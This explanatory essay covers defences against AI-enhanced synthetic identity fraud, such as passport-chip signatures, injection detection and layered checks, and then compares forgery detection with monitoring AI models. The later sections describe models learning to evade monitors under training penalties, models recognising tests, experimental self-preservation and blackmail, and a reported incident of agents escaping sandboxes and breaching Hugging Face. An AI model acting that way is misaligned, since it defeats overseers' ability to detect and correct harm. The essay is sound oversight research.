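Generators give fraudsters speed, scale and more convincing supporting material, according to the Federal Reserve's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Increases Synthetic Identity Fraud Threats*. They can produce the documents and photographs that make an invented person look real. They can't shorten the time it takes to build a repayment history, but they may let one fraudster maintain many more identities at once.

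Evidence of a resulting surge is mixed. TransUnion's *Detecting Synthetic Identity Fraud Enhanced by AI* cites a Datos Insights survey in which 40% of financial institutions had seen more attacks linked to generative AI, and 29% had seen deepfakes in attempted synthetic fraud. A Federal Reserve blog post cites a report that synthetic identity fraud increased eightfold worldwide in 2025. But SentiLink analysed more than 170 million US applications for the first half of 2026 and found a lower rate of synthetic fraud than a year earlier. The rate remained between 0.5% and 0.9%, as in all the company's previous reports.

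SentiLink's data covers actual applications, so it is better evidence about US lenders than a survey of impressions. It shows no surge, but it counts only the synthetic identities that SentiLink can recognise.

SentiLink's *Identity Theft Hit a Record 6.12% of Applications in Early 2026* (2026) puts identity theft at about one application in 16, at least six times the company's rate for synthetic identities. Checks against government records may have led some fraudsters to steal complete identities, which pass those checks, but the two rates alone can't establish that.

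Image generators may matter most after a record check returns "No". Most applicants who get this result are honest, so a lender will often ask them for more evidence instead of refusing them. If the lender accepts a photograph of a document, a fraudster whose invented details failed the check can submit a generated image.

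## What protects an identity check when fakes look real?

A lender that accepts a photograph of a document has to judge whether the picture is real, which depends on forgeries leaving traces. It could instead ask for something a forger can't produce however good his generator is, such as data with a government's digital signature. Checking a signature is reliable only if the government keeps its signing key secret and gives documents to the right people, and it works only for customers who have documents that contain signed data.

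### How does a bank check a passport chip?

A passport's chip holds the text of the machine-readable strip, the holder's portrait and a file signed by the issuing state. According to Microblink's *Passport Chip*, a reader, such as a phone, must come within about 4 cm of the chip and unlock it with a key derived from the printed strip.

The bank's software then checks the signature. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), which sets passport standards, calls this passive authentication. It has four steps:

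1. The software calculates a hash of the text and of the portrait. A hash is a short code that changes if anything in the data changes.
2. It compares these hashes with the ones in the signed file.
3. It checks the file's signature with the public key of the office that signed it.
4. It checks that the issuing country's own top-level certificate vouches for that public key.

*Authenticity of ePassports*, by the chip-reading software company ReadID, puts the country certificates at the top of the "chain of trust". The bank therefore needs an authentic certificate from every country whose passports it accepts. It should also run the checks on its own server, because a forger controls his own phone and could make it report that the passport passed.

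A valid signature shows that the issuing state stored the data and that nobody has changed it since. A forger who altered one digit of a birth date would need the state's secret key to make a new signature. The bank can also compare the selfie with the signed portrait, which stops a forger who has put his own picture on someone else's document.

### What does a valid signature leave open?

Some chips also support a check for copies. The table shows what each check does against five methods.

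| Forger's method | Signature check | Copy check | Face match with the signed portrait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered name or portrait | Stops it | Not needed | Not needed |
| Copied chip data | Passes | Stops it | Stops it unless he fakes the holder's face |
| Stolen passport | Passes | Passes | Stops it unless he fakes the holder's face |
| Relay to a genuine chip elsewhere | Passes | Passes | Stops it unless he fakes the holder's face |
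| Genuine passport obtained under a false name | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Signicat, which sells identity checks, says copying a chip's contents, including the signature, is trivial. To detect copies, the bank can send the chip a random number. A genuine chip signs the number with a second secret key that never leaves the chip, and the bank checks the answer against a public key in the state-signed data. ICAO makes this feature optional. Signicat finds that support varies widely between countries and that older documents may lack it.

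Das and colleagues warn that chips are also vulnerable to relay attacks, in which a forger forwards the bank's messages to a genuine chip elsewhere and sends back its responses. A bank can't easily detect this in a remote check, because an honest applicant's phone also passes messages between the chip and the bank. The copy check therefore shows that a genuine chip responded, but not who is holding it.

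The chip prevents forged documents but not forged faces. A forger who uses a stolen passport or a relay still has to show the holder's face, and may do so by injecting a deepfake.

Even the face match fails if the state gave a genuine passport to the wrong person. The Secure Identity Alliance's *Understanding Public Key Infrastructure (PKI) in Passport Management* calls such a passport a "Falsely Obtained Genuine" document. The signature certifies whatever the state accepted, which could include a morphed portrait that resembles two people.

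A forger can also disable the chip. When a passport's chip doesn't respond, ICAO advises border officers to check whether the passport should have one and, if so, to look for tampering. A bank that accepts a photograph whenever the chip fails to respond lets forgers avoid the signature check. But some honest customers also have broken chips or unsuitable phones, and ICAO warns that treating every failed validation alike could send many travellers to further inspection.

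### Mobile driving licences and wallets

A mobile driving licence is a signed digital record on the holder's phone, and a digital identity wallet is an app that can hold several such records. Under the international standard for mobile licences, the issuer hashes each detail separately and signs the list of hashes. The signed list also includes a public key, and the matching private key stays on the phone.

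When a bank asks for the holder's name and portrait, she approves the request on her phone. The phone sends those details, the issuer's signed list of hashes, and a new signature that is valid only for this session. The bank checks both signatures and confirms that the hashes of the details it received match the list. A forger who copies the record can't use it without the phone's key, and a recording of an earlier session fails because each session needs a new signature.

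Because the issuer hashes each detail separately, the holder can prove her age without revealing her address. This protects her privacy less at a bank, because the bank must identify her by law.

A thief who can unlock the phone can present the licence as his own, unless the bank also compares his face with the portrait. A more basic weakness is how the licence gets onto the phone. If the issuer relies on a photographed card and a selfie, a forger who passes that check receives a genuine licence on his own phone, and every later signature will be valid.

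NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (SP 800-63-4, 2025) grade identity evidence on both its security features and how the issuer checked the holder. The top grade, "superior", requires a digital signature from the issuer and an attended enrolment that confirmed the person's physical existence. A signed record issued after an unattended check would not qualify.

### Proof without a chip

If a customer's ID has no chip, a provider can still check more than a picture. NIST lets providers post a code to an address they have confirmed in records, or make a tiny deposit into an existing bank account and ask the applicant for the amount. A perfect image of a victim's licence doesn't give a forger access to their letterbox or bank account.

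These proofs are weaker than a signature. A thief can intercept post. He can also receive codes sent by phone if he has moved the victim's number to his own device, so NIST recommends checking whether the number was recently transferred. None of these proofs stops a fraudster who has invented a person and receives the post himself. Checks against government records are more useful in that case.

### Did the image come from a camera?

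Most remote checks still need a picture of the applicant's face, so the bank has to know that the picture came directly from a camera. This is essential because genuine images can be stolen. Persona (2026), an identity company, points out that a real photograph of a victim can pass image analysis because nothing in it is fake.

CEN's specification on injection attacks, CEN/TS 18099, distinguishes the method of injection from the "instrument", the image or video injected. If a forger feeds a deepfake through a virtual camera (software that imitates a physical camera), a bank can try to detect either the virtual camera or the deepfake. Detecting the virtual camera works equally well whether the forger injects a perfect deepfake or a stolen photograph.

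NIST requires both defences. Providers must look for signs such as virtual cameras, software that imitates a phone, and phones with their built-in restrictions removed. They must also analyse all submitted media for forgery.

NIST also recommends device attestation, in which a phone's secure hardware certifies the state of the device. Attestation can't show what is in front of the lens, so a forger can still point an intact phone at a screen. But the forger then has to use a presentation attack, and the best liveness systems detect screens easily.

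CEN/TS 18099 also sets out how laboratories should test these defences. The laboratories combine injection methods with types of forged media, and rate each attack by factors such as the time, expertise and equipment it needs. They test whether the defences let genuine users through. The specification excludes cryptographic features, so passing the tests is not evidence that a phone's attestation is secure.

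CEN approved the specification in October 2024 for an initial three years and has not yet decided whether to make it a full European standard. Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026) reports that the laboratory iBeta now offers tests against the specification and that ISO/IEC plan their own standard for 2027.

Companies have begun to advertise their test results. iProov's *Injection Attack Resilience in Liveness* says the company's product blocked every injection attempt in 40 days of independent testing and wrongly rejected 1.3% of users. Unlike many vendors' claims, this covers both missed attacks and wrongly rejected users. But a test's strength depends on how many different attacks the testers tried, and its length is a poor measure of that.

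### What limits does NIST set?

NIST wrote its guidelines for services used by US federal agencies, and private banks can use them as a benchmark. The error limits vary enormously between steps:

| Error | Highest rate allowed |
|---|---|
| Face match accepts a stranger | 1 in 10,000 |
| Face match rejects the right person | 1 in 100 |
| Search of existing customers finds a false match | 1 in 1,000 searches |
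| Liveness check accepts an impostor's presentation attack | Under 7% |
| Document check accepts a fraudulent document | 10% |
| Document check rejects a genuine document | 10% |
| Forgery analysis misses injected or manipulated media | No limit |

The strictest limit applies to the step that already worked best in the DHS tests. Biometric Update reports that NIST tightened that limit from 1 in 1,000 because the technology had improved. For forged media, providers must measure how often their software misses known forgeries and give client organisations that figure on request, but a provider could miss half of them and still comply if it documented the result.

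The limits for documents apply only to checks of photographs, not to cryptographic checks such as reading a chip. NIST also requires that a face system's error rate for any sex, age group or skin tone be at most 25% higher than its overall rate. If a system rejects 0.6% of all genuine users, it may reject at most 0.75% of the genuine users in any one group.

### How much do several layers help?

Suppose a bank uses three checks that each miss 10% of attacks. If the misses are independent, only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1% of attacks get past all three. But if 2% of attacks beat all three for a shared reason, such as every check examining the same injected video, at least 20 times as many get through.

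To calculate the total, we assume that each check still misses 10% of attacks overall. Each check then misses about 8.2% of the attacks that don't exploit the shared weakness, so about 0.05% of all attacks get past all three checks by chance. The table shows what a fourth check would add.

| Checks | Attacks that pass |
|---|---|
| Three independent checks | 0.1% |
| Three checks with a shared weakness | 2.05% |
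| The same three, plus a fourth with that weakness | 2.00% |
| The same three, plus an independent fourth that misses 10% | 0.21% |

A bank that has two deepfake detectors therefore usually gains more from a chip read than from a third detector. Each extra check also makes the bank reject more honest applicants.

Miyachi and Uys provide some evidence about shared weaknesses. They tested BitMind's image detector, which averages the outputs of four networks, on about 97,000 images covering 31 kinds of fake. One network scored an AUROC of 0.21 on a set of face swaps, far worse than chance, while two others scored 0.95 on the same set. Each network failed badly on a different kind of fake, but the averaged output never scored below 0.85 on any of them.

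Poor image quality, however, weakened several networks at once. On shrunken face-swap images, the networks' average scored 0.73, while the best single network scored 0.83. A bank whose customers send small, compressed photographs could lose much of the benefit of combining detectors.

### Comparing applications with each other

Forgers who reuse a template leave evidence across many applications, even if each one looks acceptable alone. Small differences become detectable with enough samples from one source. Li, Ren and colleagues (2026) used this principle to search 20,448 Canadian identity documents that customers had submitted to Persona (*Layout-Aware Representation Learning for Open-Set ID Fraud Discovery*).

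The researchers started with a general-purpose image network and trained it on US documents to recognise layouts, not forgeries. The network turns each image into 512 numbers, which are similar for documents that look alike. Software then grouped the Canadian documents by these numbers, and the researchers refined the groups over several rounds by splitting them, merging them and removing outliers.

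Three dense groups far from any legitimate layout contained printed copies of passports, with a different design in each group. Reviewers confirmed 276 frauds, of which Persona's existing detectors and its searches for shared details had together found only 54.

The network had never trained on Canadian documents and did not need examples of these forgeries, so the method can find a kind of fraud that nobody has labelled. It also saves reviewers work, because they can inspect a few documents from a group instead of all of them.

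However, Persona's researchers ran the study on the company's own traffic. They did not measure overall recall, arguing that production labels are incomplete, so the number of frauds the method missed is unknown. All 276 were printed copies with no sign of generative AI, so clustering may work less well on generated documents.

Forgers can also keep groups of linked accounts too small to notice. *Fraud Detection Through Large-Scale Graph Clustering with Heterogeneous Link Transformation* (2025), whose method links accounts by shared details, describes fraud rings that do this by rotating devices and identities.

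A bank can also search for faces that appear on more than one account. This might have linked the ABN AMRO accounts, if the doctored selfies still resembled one another. At the highest false-match rate NIST allows, 100,000 searches could produce 100 false matches, for example between twins, so NIST forbids providers from rejecting anyone because of a match without manual review.

Banks would find more links by pooling their data. *Topological Fraud Detection in Latent Transaction Spaces* (2026) simulated banks that shared coded device fingerprints and counts of confirmed fraud, but no customer records. The benefit grew with the number of banks and matched what one bank would gain from holding every bank's history. The simulation used card payments, where a fraud ring reuses a device in quick bursts. The benefit could be smaller for identity checks, because they produce fewer events per device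 and banks may take months to confirm fraud.

### Does continuous retraining work in practice?

Banks can also try to keep up with generators by retraining their detectors continuously. In the competition that supplies BitMind's training data, participants submit detectors as well as fakes. New fakes enter the test material about every four hours, and BitMind bases its next version on the winning detector.

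Miyachi and Uys, who work for BitMind, evaluated the system themselves and did not separate the effect of newer data from that of better designs. With its threshold set to flag only 1% of genuine images, the April 2026 version caught 58% of fake images that had circulated in 2024. Even a recently updated detector would let many fakes through at a threshold that banks could tolerate.

*How Effective Are Publicly Accessible Deepfake Detection Tools?* (Rettinger, Beaumont and colleagues, 2026) reports an outside test in which professional investigators tried six public tools on authentic, altered and AI-generated images. The AI classifiers seldom flagged authentic images but missed many fakes. Miyachi and Uys say that BitMind's detector was among the tools tested, and accept that low recall is a problem. The test did not compare successive versions of the detector, so only BitMind has provided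 evidence that its updates help.

Frequent updates make independent testing harder, because a laboratory certifies a version that the vendor may soon replace. NIST requires periodic independent tests of face systems and recommends that providers run their own tests as vendors update them. A bank should likewise test updates on a fixed set of genuine applications. Otherwise, an update that catches more forgeries could start rejecting honest customers without the bank noticing.

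### What can people add?

In the test by Rettinger and colleagues, human evaluators consistently outperformed all six tools. This supports keeping people in identity checks, but the evaluators were professional investigators, and a bank employee who has a minute per application may do much worse.

People are also more useful if they can gather new evidence. NIST requires agents in live video sessions to make unpredictable requests, such as asking the applicant to move an object between the camera and their face. This may disrupt a real-time face swap, though better software could prevent that. An agent who doubts a document can ask the applicant to have its chip read or to visit a branch.

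A forger can bribe a reviewer, so NIST requires controls against collusion by staff. It also requires yearly reassessment of staff's ability to compare faces and inspect documents.

### Limits on new accounts

A bank can also reduce what a successful forgery is worth. Suppose each attempt costs a forger €20 and one in ten succeeds, so each account costs him €200 on average. If he can take €1,000 from an account, he will keep trying. If transfer limits cap that at €150, he loses money, even though the detector has not improved.

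The bank can relax the limits as it learns more about the customer. NIST recommends checking how long an applicant's phone or email account has existed and watching for unusual bursts of activity. It also requires providers to send a notice to a confirmed address, telling the person that someone has verified an identity in their name and how to dispute it. The notice can expose identity theft within days, but it can't expose a synthetic identity.

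Limits inconvenience honest customers, who may need to receive a salary or pay rent at once. They also do little against patient fraudsters, such as those who spend months building a synthetic identity before borrowing.

### Exclusion, privacy and weaker channels

Requiring stronger proof excludes people who don't have it. NIST names groups who may struggle with standard checks, including older people, disabled people, homeless people, and victims of identity theft or natural disasters. Besides trusted referees, it recommends letting someone who knows the applicant vouch for them.

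Some defences also require more personal data. Searching for repeated faces requires a database of faces, which thieves could steal and use to make new forgeries. NIST requires providers to get explicit consent for collecting biometric data, publish a deletion policy, and complete a privacy assessment before introducing any fraud check. Signed records can reduce the data stored, since a bank that verifies a signature has less reason to keep photographs of documents.

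Every alternative way for honest customers to prove their identity is also open to forgers, who will choose the weakest. If a chip check stops nearly all forgeries but anyone who says their chip is broken can submit a photograph instead, forgers will say their chip is broken and use the photograph check.

The chip check can still help the bank. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 applicants are forgers, and the photograph check has error rates of 5%. If 70% of honest applicants use a chip and every forger sends a photograph, the photograph check has to handle 30,700 people instead of 100,000.

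| | Everyone sends a photograph | 70% of honest applicants use a chip |
|---|---|---|
| Forgers who pass | 50 | 50 |
| Honest applicants rejected by the photograph check | 4,950 | 1,485 |
| Share of rejections that are correct | 16% | 39% |

The same 50 forgers get through, so offering the chip check has not by itself made the bank safer. But the bank now has far fewer photographs to examine and far fewer false alarms. That makes it practical to require a posted code or a careful manual review for everyone who sends a photograph, or to lower their account limits, and those measures can reduce the number of forgers who get through.

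## How far does monitoring an AI model resemble catching a forger?

AI developers have to judge outputs that they can't prove safe, just as a bank that reads passport chips still has to judge photographs from customers who can't use a chip. AI control does not assume that training has made a model trustworthy, because it has to work even if the model acts against its overseers. A monitor, often another AI model, checks the model's outputs or actions for harm, and the developer can use the result to block an action, stop the model or alert a person.

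*Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, lists four things that overseers can examine: a model's internal computations, its actions, its messages to other AI systems, and its chain of thought, which is the reasoning it writes out as it works. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes a plausible monitoring arrangement at a leading developer, based mainly on company documents. Automated monitors read the model's actions and chain of thought, other software filters and summarises the results, and people audit a limited number of cases. If those people see only what the software passes on, they can't correct what it misses, just as a bank's reviewers never see the forgeries that the bank's system approves.

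### The argument from identity fraud

The record of identity checks suggests a pessimistic argument about monitors:

1. Detectors recognise forgeries by traces that better generators stop leaving.
2. A monitor recognises harm by traces in a model's outputs.
3. Models improve, and they may adapt to their monitors.
4. A monitor's measured recall will therefore fall.

Detectors degrade mainly when nobody updates them. In the DeepSpeak tests, a detector of the same design caught almost all the newer fakes once it was trained on newer videos, so those fakes still contained detectable traces. The evidence therefore supports only the claim that a detector catches a smaller share of forgeries when they stop resembling its training data. A developer might avoid this decline in a monitor for AI models by updating the monitor, if the developer has examples to train it on.

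### Is harm like forgery?

An image is forged because of where it came from, but a program is harmful because of what it does, and this difference weakens the argument considerably. A photograph of a real licence and a generated picture of one could in theory have identical pixels, and then no detector that saw only the pixels could tell them apart. A program that deletes a company's backups does so whoever wrote it, so no harmless program for the same computer can be identical to it.

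Total variation distance limits how well any detector can separate two groups. It can shrink towards 0 for genuine and forged images as the generator improves. If a monitor sees everything that determines whether an output is harmful, the distance between harmful and harmless outputs stays at 1, because no output belongs to both groups. In that case, the proof that a perfect generator defeats every detector has no equivalent for monitoring AI models.

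A monitor can still fail because it lacks context. The same command might clear temporary files on one computer and erase the only copy of a database on another, so a monitor given only the command can't distinguish the two cases. It can also fail because it can't predict what an output would do. Total variation distance (TV) describes how well the best possible test performs, and a monitor weaker than the model it checks may perform far worse.

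Developers can make up for some of this weakness by running a model's code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the code can affect, and observing the result. A bank can't do anything comparable with a portrait. But tests cover only the inputs that someone tries. If a program misbehaves on one input in a million, 10,000 random tests have only about a 1% chance of revealing it.

A mathematical proof can cover every input, but only for a precisely stated property. Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a set of research priorities agreed by AI researchers from several countries, includes proofs about AI-written code among the methods for bounding risk. It adds that such methods can't yet give strong assurance about how the most advanced AI systems behave.

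Many outputs can't be checked by running them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a chatbot advising on whether to prescribe the blood thinner warfarin to a 75-year-old woman with an irregular heartbeat, kidney disease and a history of falls. Even an experienced doctor needs time to judge the answer. A monitor that has less medical knowledge than the chatbot may have to rely on whether the advice sounds competent, which is much like judging a licence by its appearance.

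Chains of thought resemble forgeries more closely. A model might write that it chose an answer by logic when it had used a hint it should have ignored, and Singapore AISI cites experiments in which models did this. The same explanation could be true in one case and false in another, depending on how the model reached its answer, so the text alone doesn't show whether it is accurate.

The analogy with forgery is strongest for the chain of thought, which *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, 2026), a summary of a UK AISI study, calls the most informative signal that monitors currently have. Watching actions alone provides a minimum level of oversight, which works best when harmful actions are obvious. Experts interviewed for the study disagreed about whether future models will reason entirely in their internal states. If models do, monitors will have no chain of thought to read.

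### What happens when a new model replaces an old one?

A detector of AI-written text that works on older models can fail abruptly on a new one. *Hitting a Moving Target* (2026) tested Pangram, a commercial detector, on abstracts written by several AI models. Pangram was nearly perfect on the older models, but it classed only 34% of the abstracts by GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, as wholly or partly AI-written.

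This is direct evidence of drift between language models, but weaker evidence about monitors. Pangram, like a forgery check, tries to establish origin, in this case who wrote a text. GPT-5.4 could write more like a person without making a harmful program any harder for a monitor to recognise.

The study also tested detectors that adapt to a new model using unlabelled text, and their recall almost always exceeded 89%. A developer is even better placed in one respect, because it knows which model produced each output and needs labels only for harm.

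Harmless work can also change over time. In a simulation from *Hitting a Moving Target*, detectors trained on human writing from 2010 wrongly flagged later human writing as AI text. A monitor could similarly raise more false alarms when a new model solves ordinary tasks in unfamiliar ways, and the monitor's operator might respond by raising the threshold for an alarm.

A model change can also be more sudden than a change among forgers, who switch tools one by one. If a fifth of a bank's forgers moved from the older DeepSpeak fakes to the newer ones, the older detector's overall recall would fall from 98.7% to 91.8%. If a developer moved all its work to a new model on one day, and its monitor had the same recall rates as the detector, recall would fall to 64.2% at once. No one has shown that monitors lose that much recall. But the developer knows the date in advance and can examine the new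 model first, while a bank may learn about a new generator only from attacks.

Monitors can improve along with the models they check. The arrangement in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* assumes monitors as capable as frontier models, the most advanced available. Such a monitor needs less training on specific traces than a specialised forgery detector does, but general knowledge does not guarantee reliable detection, since general-purpose models also lost recall on the AI-generated pictures that circulated on X.

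Unlike a bank's forgery detector, a stronger AI monitor may have aims of its own. Singapore AISI points out that no one has verified whether AI overseers are aligned, meaning that they pursue what their developers intend. The closest parallel in a bank to a misaligned overseer is a reviewer who takes bribes. A developer may therefore have to choose between a weaker monitor that it has good reason to trust and a stronger one that it doesn't.

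### Does a model adapt to its monitor?

Forgers adapt because they profit when a forgery passes. An AI model ordinarily changes only when its developer trains it, so the developer has much more influence over whether it adapts than an identity checker has over forgers. If training rewards the model for outputs that the monitor approves, the model is in the same position as the generator in a GAN. In *RealGen*, an image generator rewarded for fooling two detectors also became better at fooling a third.

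A penalty for outputs that the monitor flags has the same weakness. The model can avoid the penalty by doing less harm or by doing harm that the monitor doesn't recognise, and the penalty alone does not favour the first. Suppose a developer introduces such a penalty and then compares 1,000 tasks before and after:

| | Before the penalty | After the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful actions | 100 | 80 |
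| Monitor's recall | 90% | 45% |
| Harmful actions caught | 90 | 36 |
| Harmful actions missed | 10 | 44 |

The monitor's count falls by 60%, but harm falls by only 20%, and more than four times as many harmful actions go undetected. A developer that looked only at the count would think the penalty had worked very well.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a similar case at Google, where a penalty reduced a model's disclosure of shortcuts more than it reduced the shortcuts. Singapore AISI and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* both warn that training a model on a monitor's output can make the monitor less reliable.

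The developer can choose not to train the model on the monitor's verdicts, whereas a bank can't stop forgers from learning from its decisions. But choosing between models based on those verdicts can have a similar effect to training on them. If a developer tests ten versions of a model and releases the one with the fewest flags, that version may be the least harmful or the one whose harmful behavior the monitor is worst at detecting. Taylor also notes that future systems might keep updating their own parameters after deployment, which would give the developer less control over what they learn.

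### Accidents, intentions and independent forgers

Every forger intends to deceive the bank, but a model can do harm without trying to deceive anyone. It might misunderstand an instruction and delete the wrong files, with no reason to hide what it did. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, monitoring and control mechanisms can prevent many kinds of unintentional harm, but they are imperfect, especially against attacks designed to make them fail.

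For accidents, drift is therefore a better comparison than adaptation, which did far more damage to the spam filter that Dalvi and colleagues tested.

A developer still can't assume that all harm will be accidental. Singapore AISI reports that models in controlled experiments have attempted self-preservation and blackmail under specific circumstances. The experiments show that this behaviour is possible, but they can't establish how often it would occur in ordinary use. AI control has to cover it anyway, because by definition control should work even against an uncooperative model.

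A model's outputs also don't come from a market of independent forgers. A model has no supplier like OnlyFake to spread a method that works, and it has no financial motive.

The comparison is closer when the threat comes from a model's users than when the model itself works against its overseers. Users can act independently, share methods and open several accounts, as forgers do. Singapore AISI describes monitoring users as part of a "know-your-customer" approach. Evidence from identity fraud also applies more directly to misuse by users.

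Having one model instead of many forgers can make monitoring harder as well as easier. Copies of a model are probably much more alike than separate forgers are, so if the monitor misses a harmful habit in one copy, it will probably miss it in the others. But once the developer confirms one case, it knows what to look for everywhere else, much as one mismatched selfie led ABN AMRO to dozens of other accounts.

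### What can a developer do that a bank can't?

A bank sees what a forger submits but not how he made it, but a developer owns the model and can examine the computations that produced an output. A monitor that reads these computations could detect a harmful plan even if the model's written reasoning looked harmless.

Methods for monitoring a model's internal computation are still immature. Taylor reports that developers have begun to use simple versions in some products, while more advanced ones remain experimental. *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes such monitors as an efficient way to look for deception, but says that current methods are not robust or reliable.

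An incident in July 2026 shows that owning a model doesn't guarantee access to it either. AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, worked from about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. As far as Henry could find, no one examined the model's internal states.

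Henry quotes OpenAI's statement that its chain-of-thought monitoring was not running at the time of the attack, and that it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The second claim is the company's own judgement after the event, so it is poor evidence about the monitor's recall. But the incident shows that a developer can lose the benefit of a monitor for a reason unrelated to improvements in models.

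Developers can also limit a model's attempts more easily than banks can limit a forger's. A bank has to work out which applications come from the same person, while a developer already knows which model took each action. Suppose each harmful attempt has a 5% chance of getting past the monitor. If the monitor only blocks the attempts it catches, a model that makes 20 attempts has a 64% chance of getting at least one past it, the same as a persistent forger. If the developer stops the model after the first catch, the chance remains 5%.

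However, stopping a model at every flag would seldom be practical. Harmful actions are probably rare, so most flags may be false alarms, just as most of a bank's rejections are false alarms when only 1% of applicants are forgers. Once a developer starts to ignore doubtful flags or review them later, much of this advantage disappears.

A developer can also return a model to the same starting point and run the task again, while a bank can't ask a forger to repeat an application under identical conditions. If a model does something harmful in one run out of ten and the monitor catches half of those cases, 30 independent runs give the monitor about a 79% chance of catching it at least once. The chance is lower if the monitor makes the same mistake every time. Replay also requires the developer to keep the model and recreate the environment it ran in, and in the Hugging Face investigation the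 model wasn't available.

UK AISI lists safeguards that go beyond watching a model's actions: blocking suspicious outputs, undoing them, and asking the model for new ones. The experts it interviewed disagreed about whether such measures will be enough to prevent harm.

A forger may need to get only one image past a check, but a harmful project by an AI agent can take many steps. If a monitor has a 20% chance of recognising each step as harmful, and the steps are independent, it has an 89% chance of catching at least one of ten steps. Real steps are seldom independent, and each may look harmless alone. Still, a monitor that reads the whole sequence has more evidence than a bank that sees one licence and one selfie.

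### Where does the monitor have the harder task?

Banks eventually confirm some of the frauds they missed, and those cases help them measure and retrain their detectors. Developers probably have far fewer confirmed cases of serious harm by a model, so even a perfect result on those cases leaves a monitor's true miss rate uncertain. A monitor that misses about 14% of cases would still catch 20 out of 20 about 5% of the time.

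Developers can stage more cases, just as banks can submit test forgeries. But a model may behave differently if it recognises a test, whereas a forged licence is the same either way. Singapore AISI reports that models can now often tell when someone is testing them, which makes the results less trustworthy. A monitor could therefore perform well on staged cases but miss harm that takes another form in real work.

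A miss can also do more harm in AI monitoring than in identity checks. If a bank lets 50 forgers through and loses €1,000 to each, it can compare the €50,000 loss with the price of a better check and use the cases to improve its detector. Some harm by AI models can't be undone. A developer can restore a deleted file from a backup but can't make a secret private again after a model has published it.

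For harm of this kind, average recall is a poor guide to safety. A monitor that catches 99% of harmful attempts has a 63% chance of missing at least one in 100 independent attempts. To keep that chance below 1%, it would need recall of about 99.99%. The best document system in the DHS test caught 99.1% of fakes, which may be acceptable for a bank that can absorb the remaining losses. Whether similar recall is acceptable for a monitor depends on what the model could do with one undetected action.

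### Will measured recall fall?

A monitor's measured recall can stay high while its true recall falls. A developer that seldom discovers what its monitor missed would overestimate recall, as lenders do when they fail to identify synthetic identities. Measured recall would also stay high if the developer kept testing the monitor on old cases after the model had changed.

Evidence about monitoring itself gives more reason for concern about true recall than the forgery analogy does. UK AISI concluded in May 2026 that existing oversight methods largely work well on current systems but depend on properties that may not last, such as reasoning in readable text. That forecast is partly a judgement, based on 25 expert interviews, a literature review and the institute's own analysis. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that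 many of these properties were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

We can't infer a specific loss of recall from a weakening of the properties that monitoring relies on, and a better monitor could make up for some of the decline. But developers don't routinely track many of these properties, and UK AISI warns that some loss of oversight could therefore go unnoticed.

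## What should designers of AI monitoring take from identity fraud?

Designers can use the record of identity fraud to work out how to measure AI monitors and limit the damage when they fail, but not to predict how well a particular monitor will perform.

### A million outputs

Suppose an AI model produces a million outputs, ten of them harmful, and its monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. The table shows the results at the two recall rates that Richings and colleagues measured for their older deepfake detector, one on videos like its training data and one on newer videos.

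| | Recall 98.7% | Recall 64.2% |
|---|---|---|
| Flags for reviewers | about 1,010 | about 1,006 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 1.0% | 0.6% |
| Harmful outputs missed, on average | 0.13 | 3.6 |
| Chance of missing at least one, if misses are independent | 12% | 99% |

The monitor with lower recall misses about 28 times as many harmful outputs, but reviewers receive only three or four fewer flags. The number of false alarms would typically vary by about 30 from one batch of a million outputs to the next, so nobody could notice the decline by counting flags.

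The example also assumes an optimistic false alarm rate of 0.1%. The deepfake detector reached those recall rates while wrongly flagging 2.7% and 4.2% of real videos, and a threshold strict enough for 0.1% would have caught fewer fakes. At 4.2%, a million outputs would produce about 42,000 false alarms. If each flag takes ten minutes to review, one person working full-time would need about four weeks to review 1,000 flags and more than three years to review 42,000.

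A developer should work out how many flags its reviewers can handle, set the threshold to match, and report recall at that threshold. Tests of identity checks strongly support this, because equal error rates did not show how many genuine documents the models rejected at strict thresholds. But measuring a false alarm rate of 0.1% takes a lot of work, because observing about 100 false alarms requires 100,000 outputs that someone has confirmed to be harmless.

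Real volumes can be far larger than a million. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's search for cases in which its Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. A first scan for signs of internet access narrowed about 481 million transcripts to 9.2 million. At one minute each, a person would have needed about 80 years of full-time work to review those, and Anthropic used Claude to do it.

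### When should a recall figure expire?

A recall figure measures how a monitor performed on the outputs of particular models. Once the monitored model changes, a developer should treat the figure as out of date and retest the monitor on the new model's outputs before relying on it. Testing the monitor only on the model it was built for would be like testing the older deepfake detector only on 2024 videos, where it still catches 98.7% of fakes.

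That detector shows that a recall figure can go badly out of date, but not that it always will. *TwinD* (2026) describes a detector of forged faces whose AUROC was between 91.4% and 97.4% on four commercial generators it had never trained on. The best earlier detector averaged 20.8 points lower across 17 generators. These results are encouraging, but a detector with a high AUROC can still miss many fakes. The outdated deepfake detector missed more than a third of them with an AUROC of 90.2%, only slightly lower than TwinD's.

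A change of model is a better reason to retest a monitor than a set number of months passing, because a generator's unfamiliarity to detectors explained their failures better than its age did. Pellegrini and colleagues cite earlier work in which detectors performed significantly worse after major changes in generator design. Scheduled retests are still useful as a backstop, because people may start using an unchanged model for different work.

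Retesting takes time just before a release, when delay may be expensive, and requires labelled examples of harm from the new model. Biswas reports that developers can estimate without labels how well a detector recognises a new generator. A similar method might give early warning that a monitor is failing, but his evidence comes from deepfakes.

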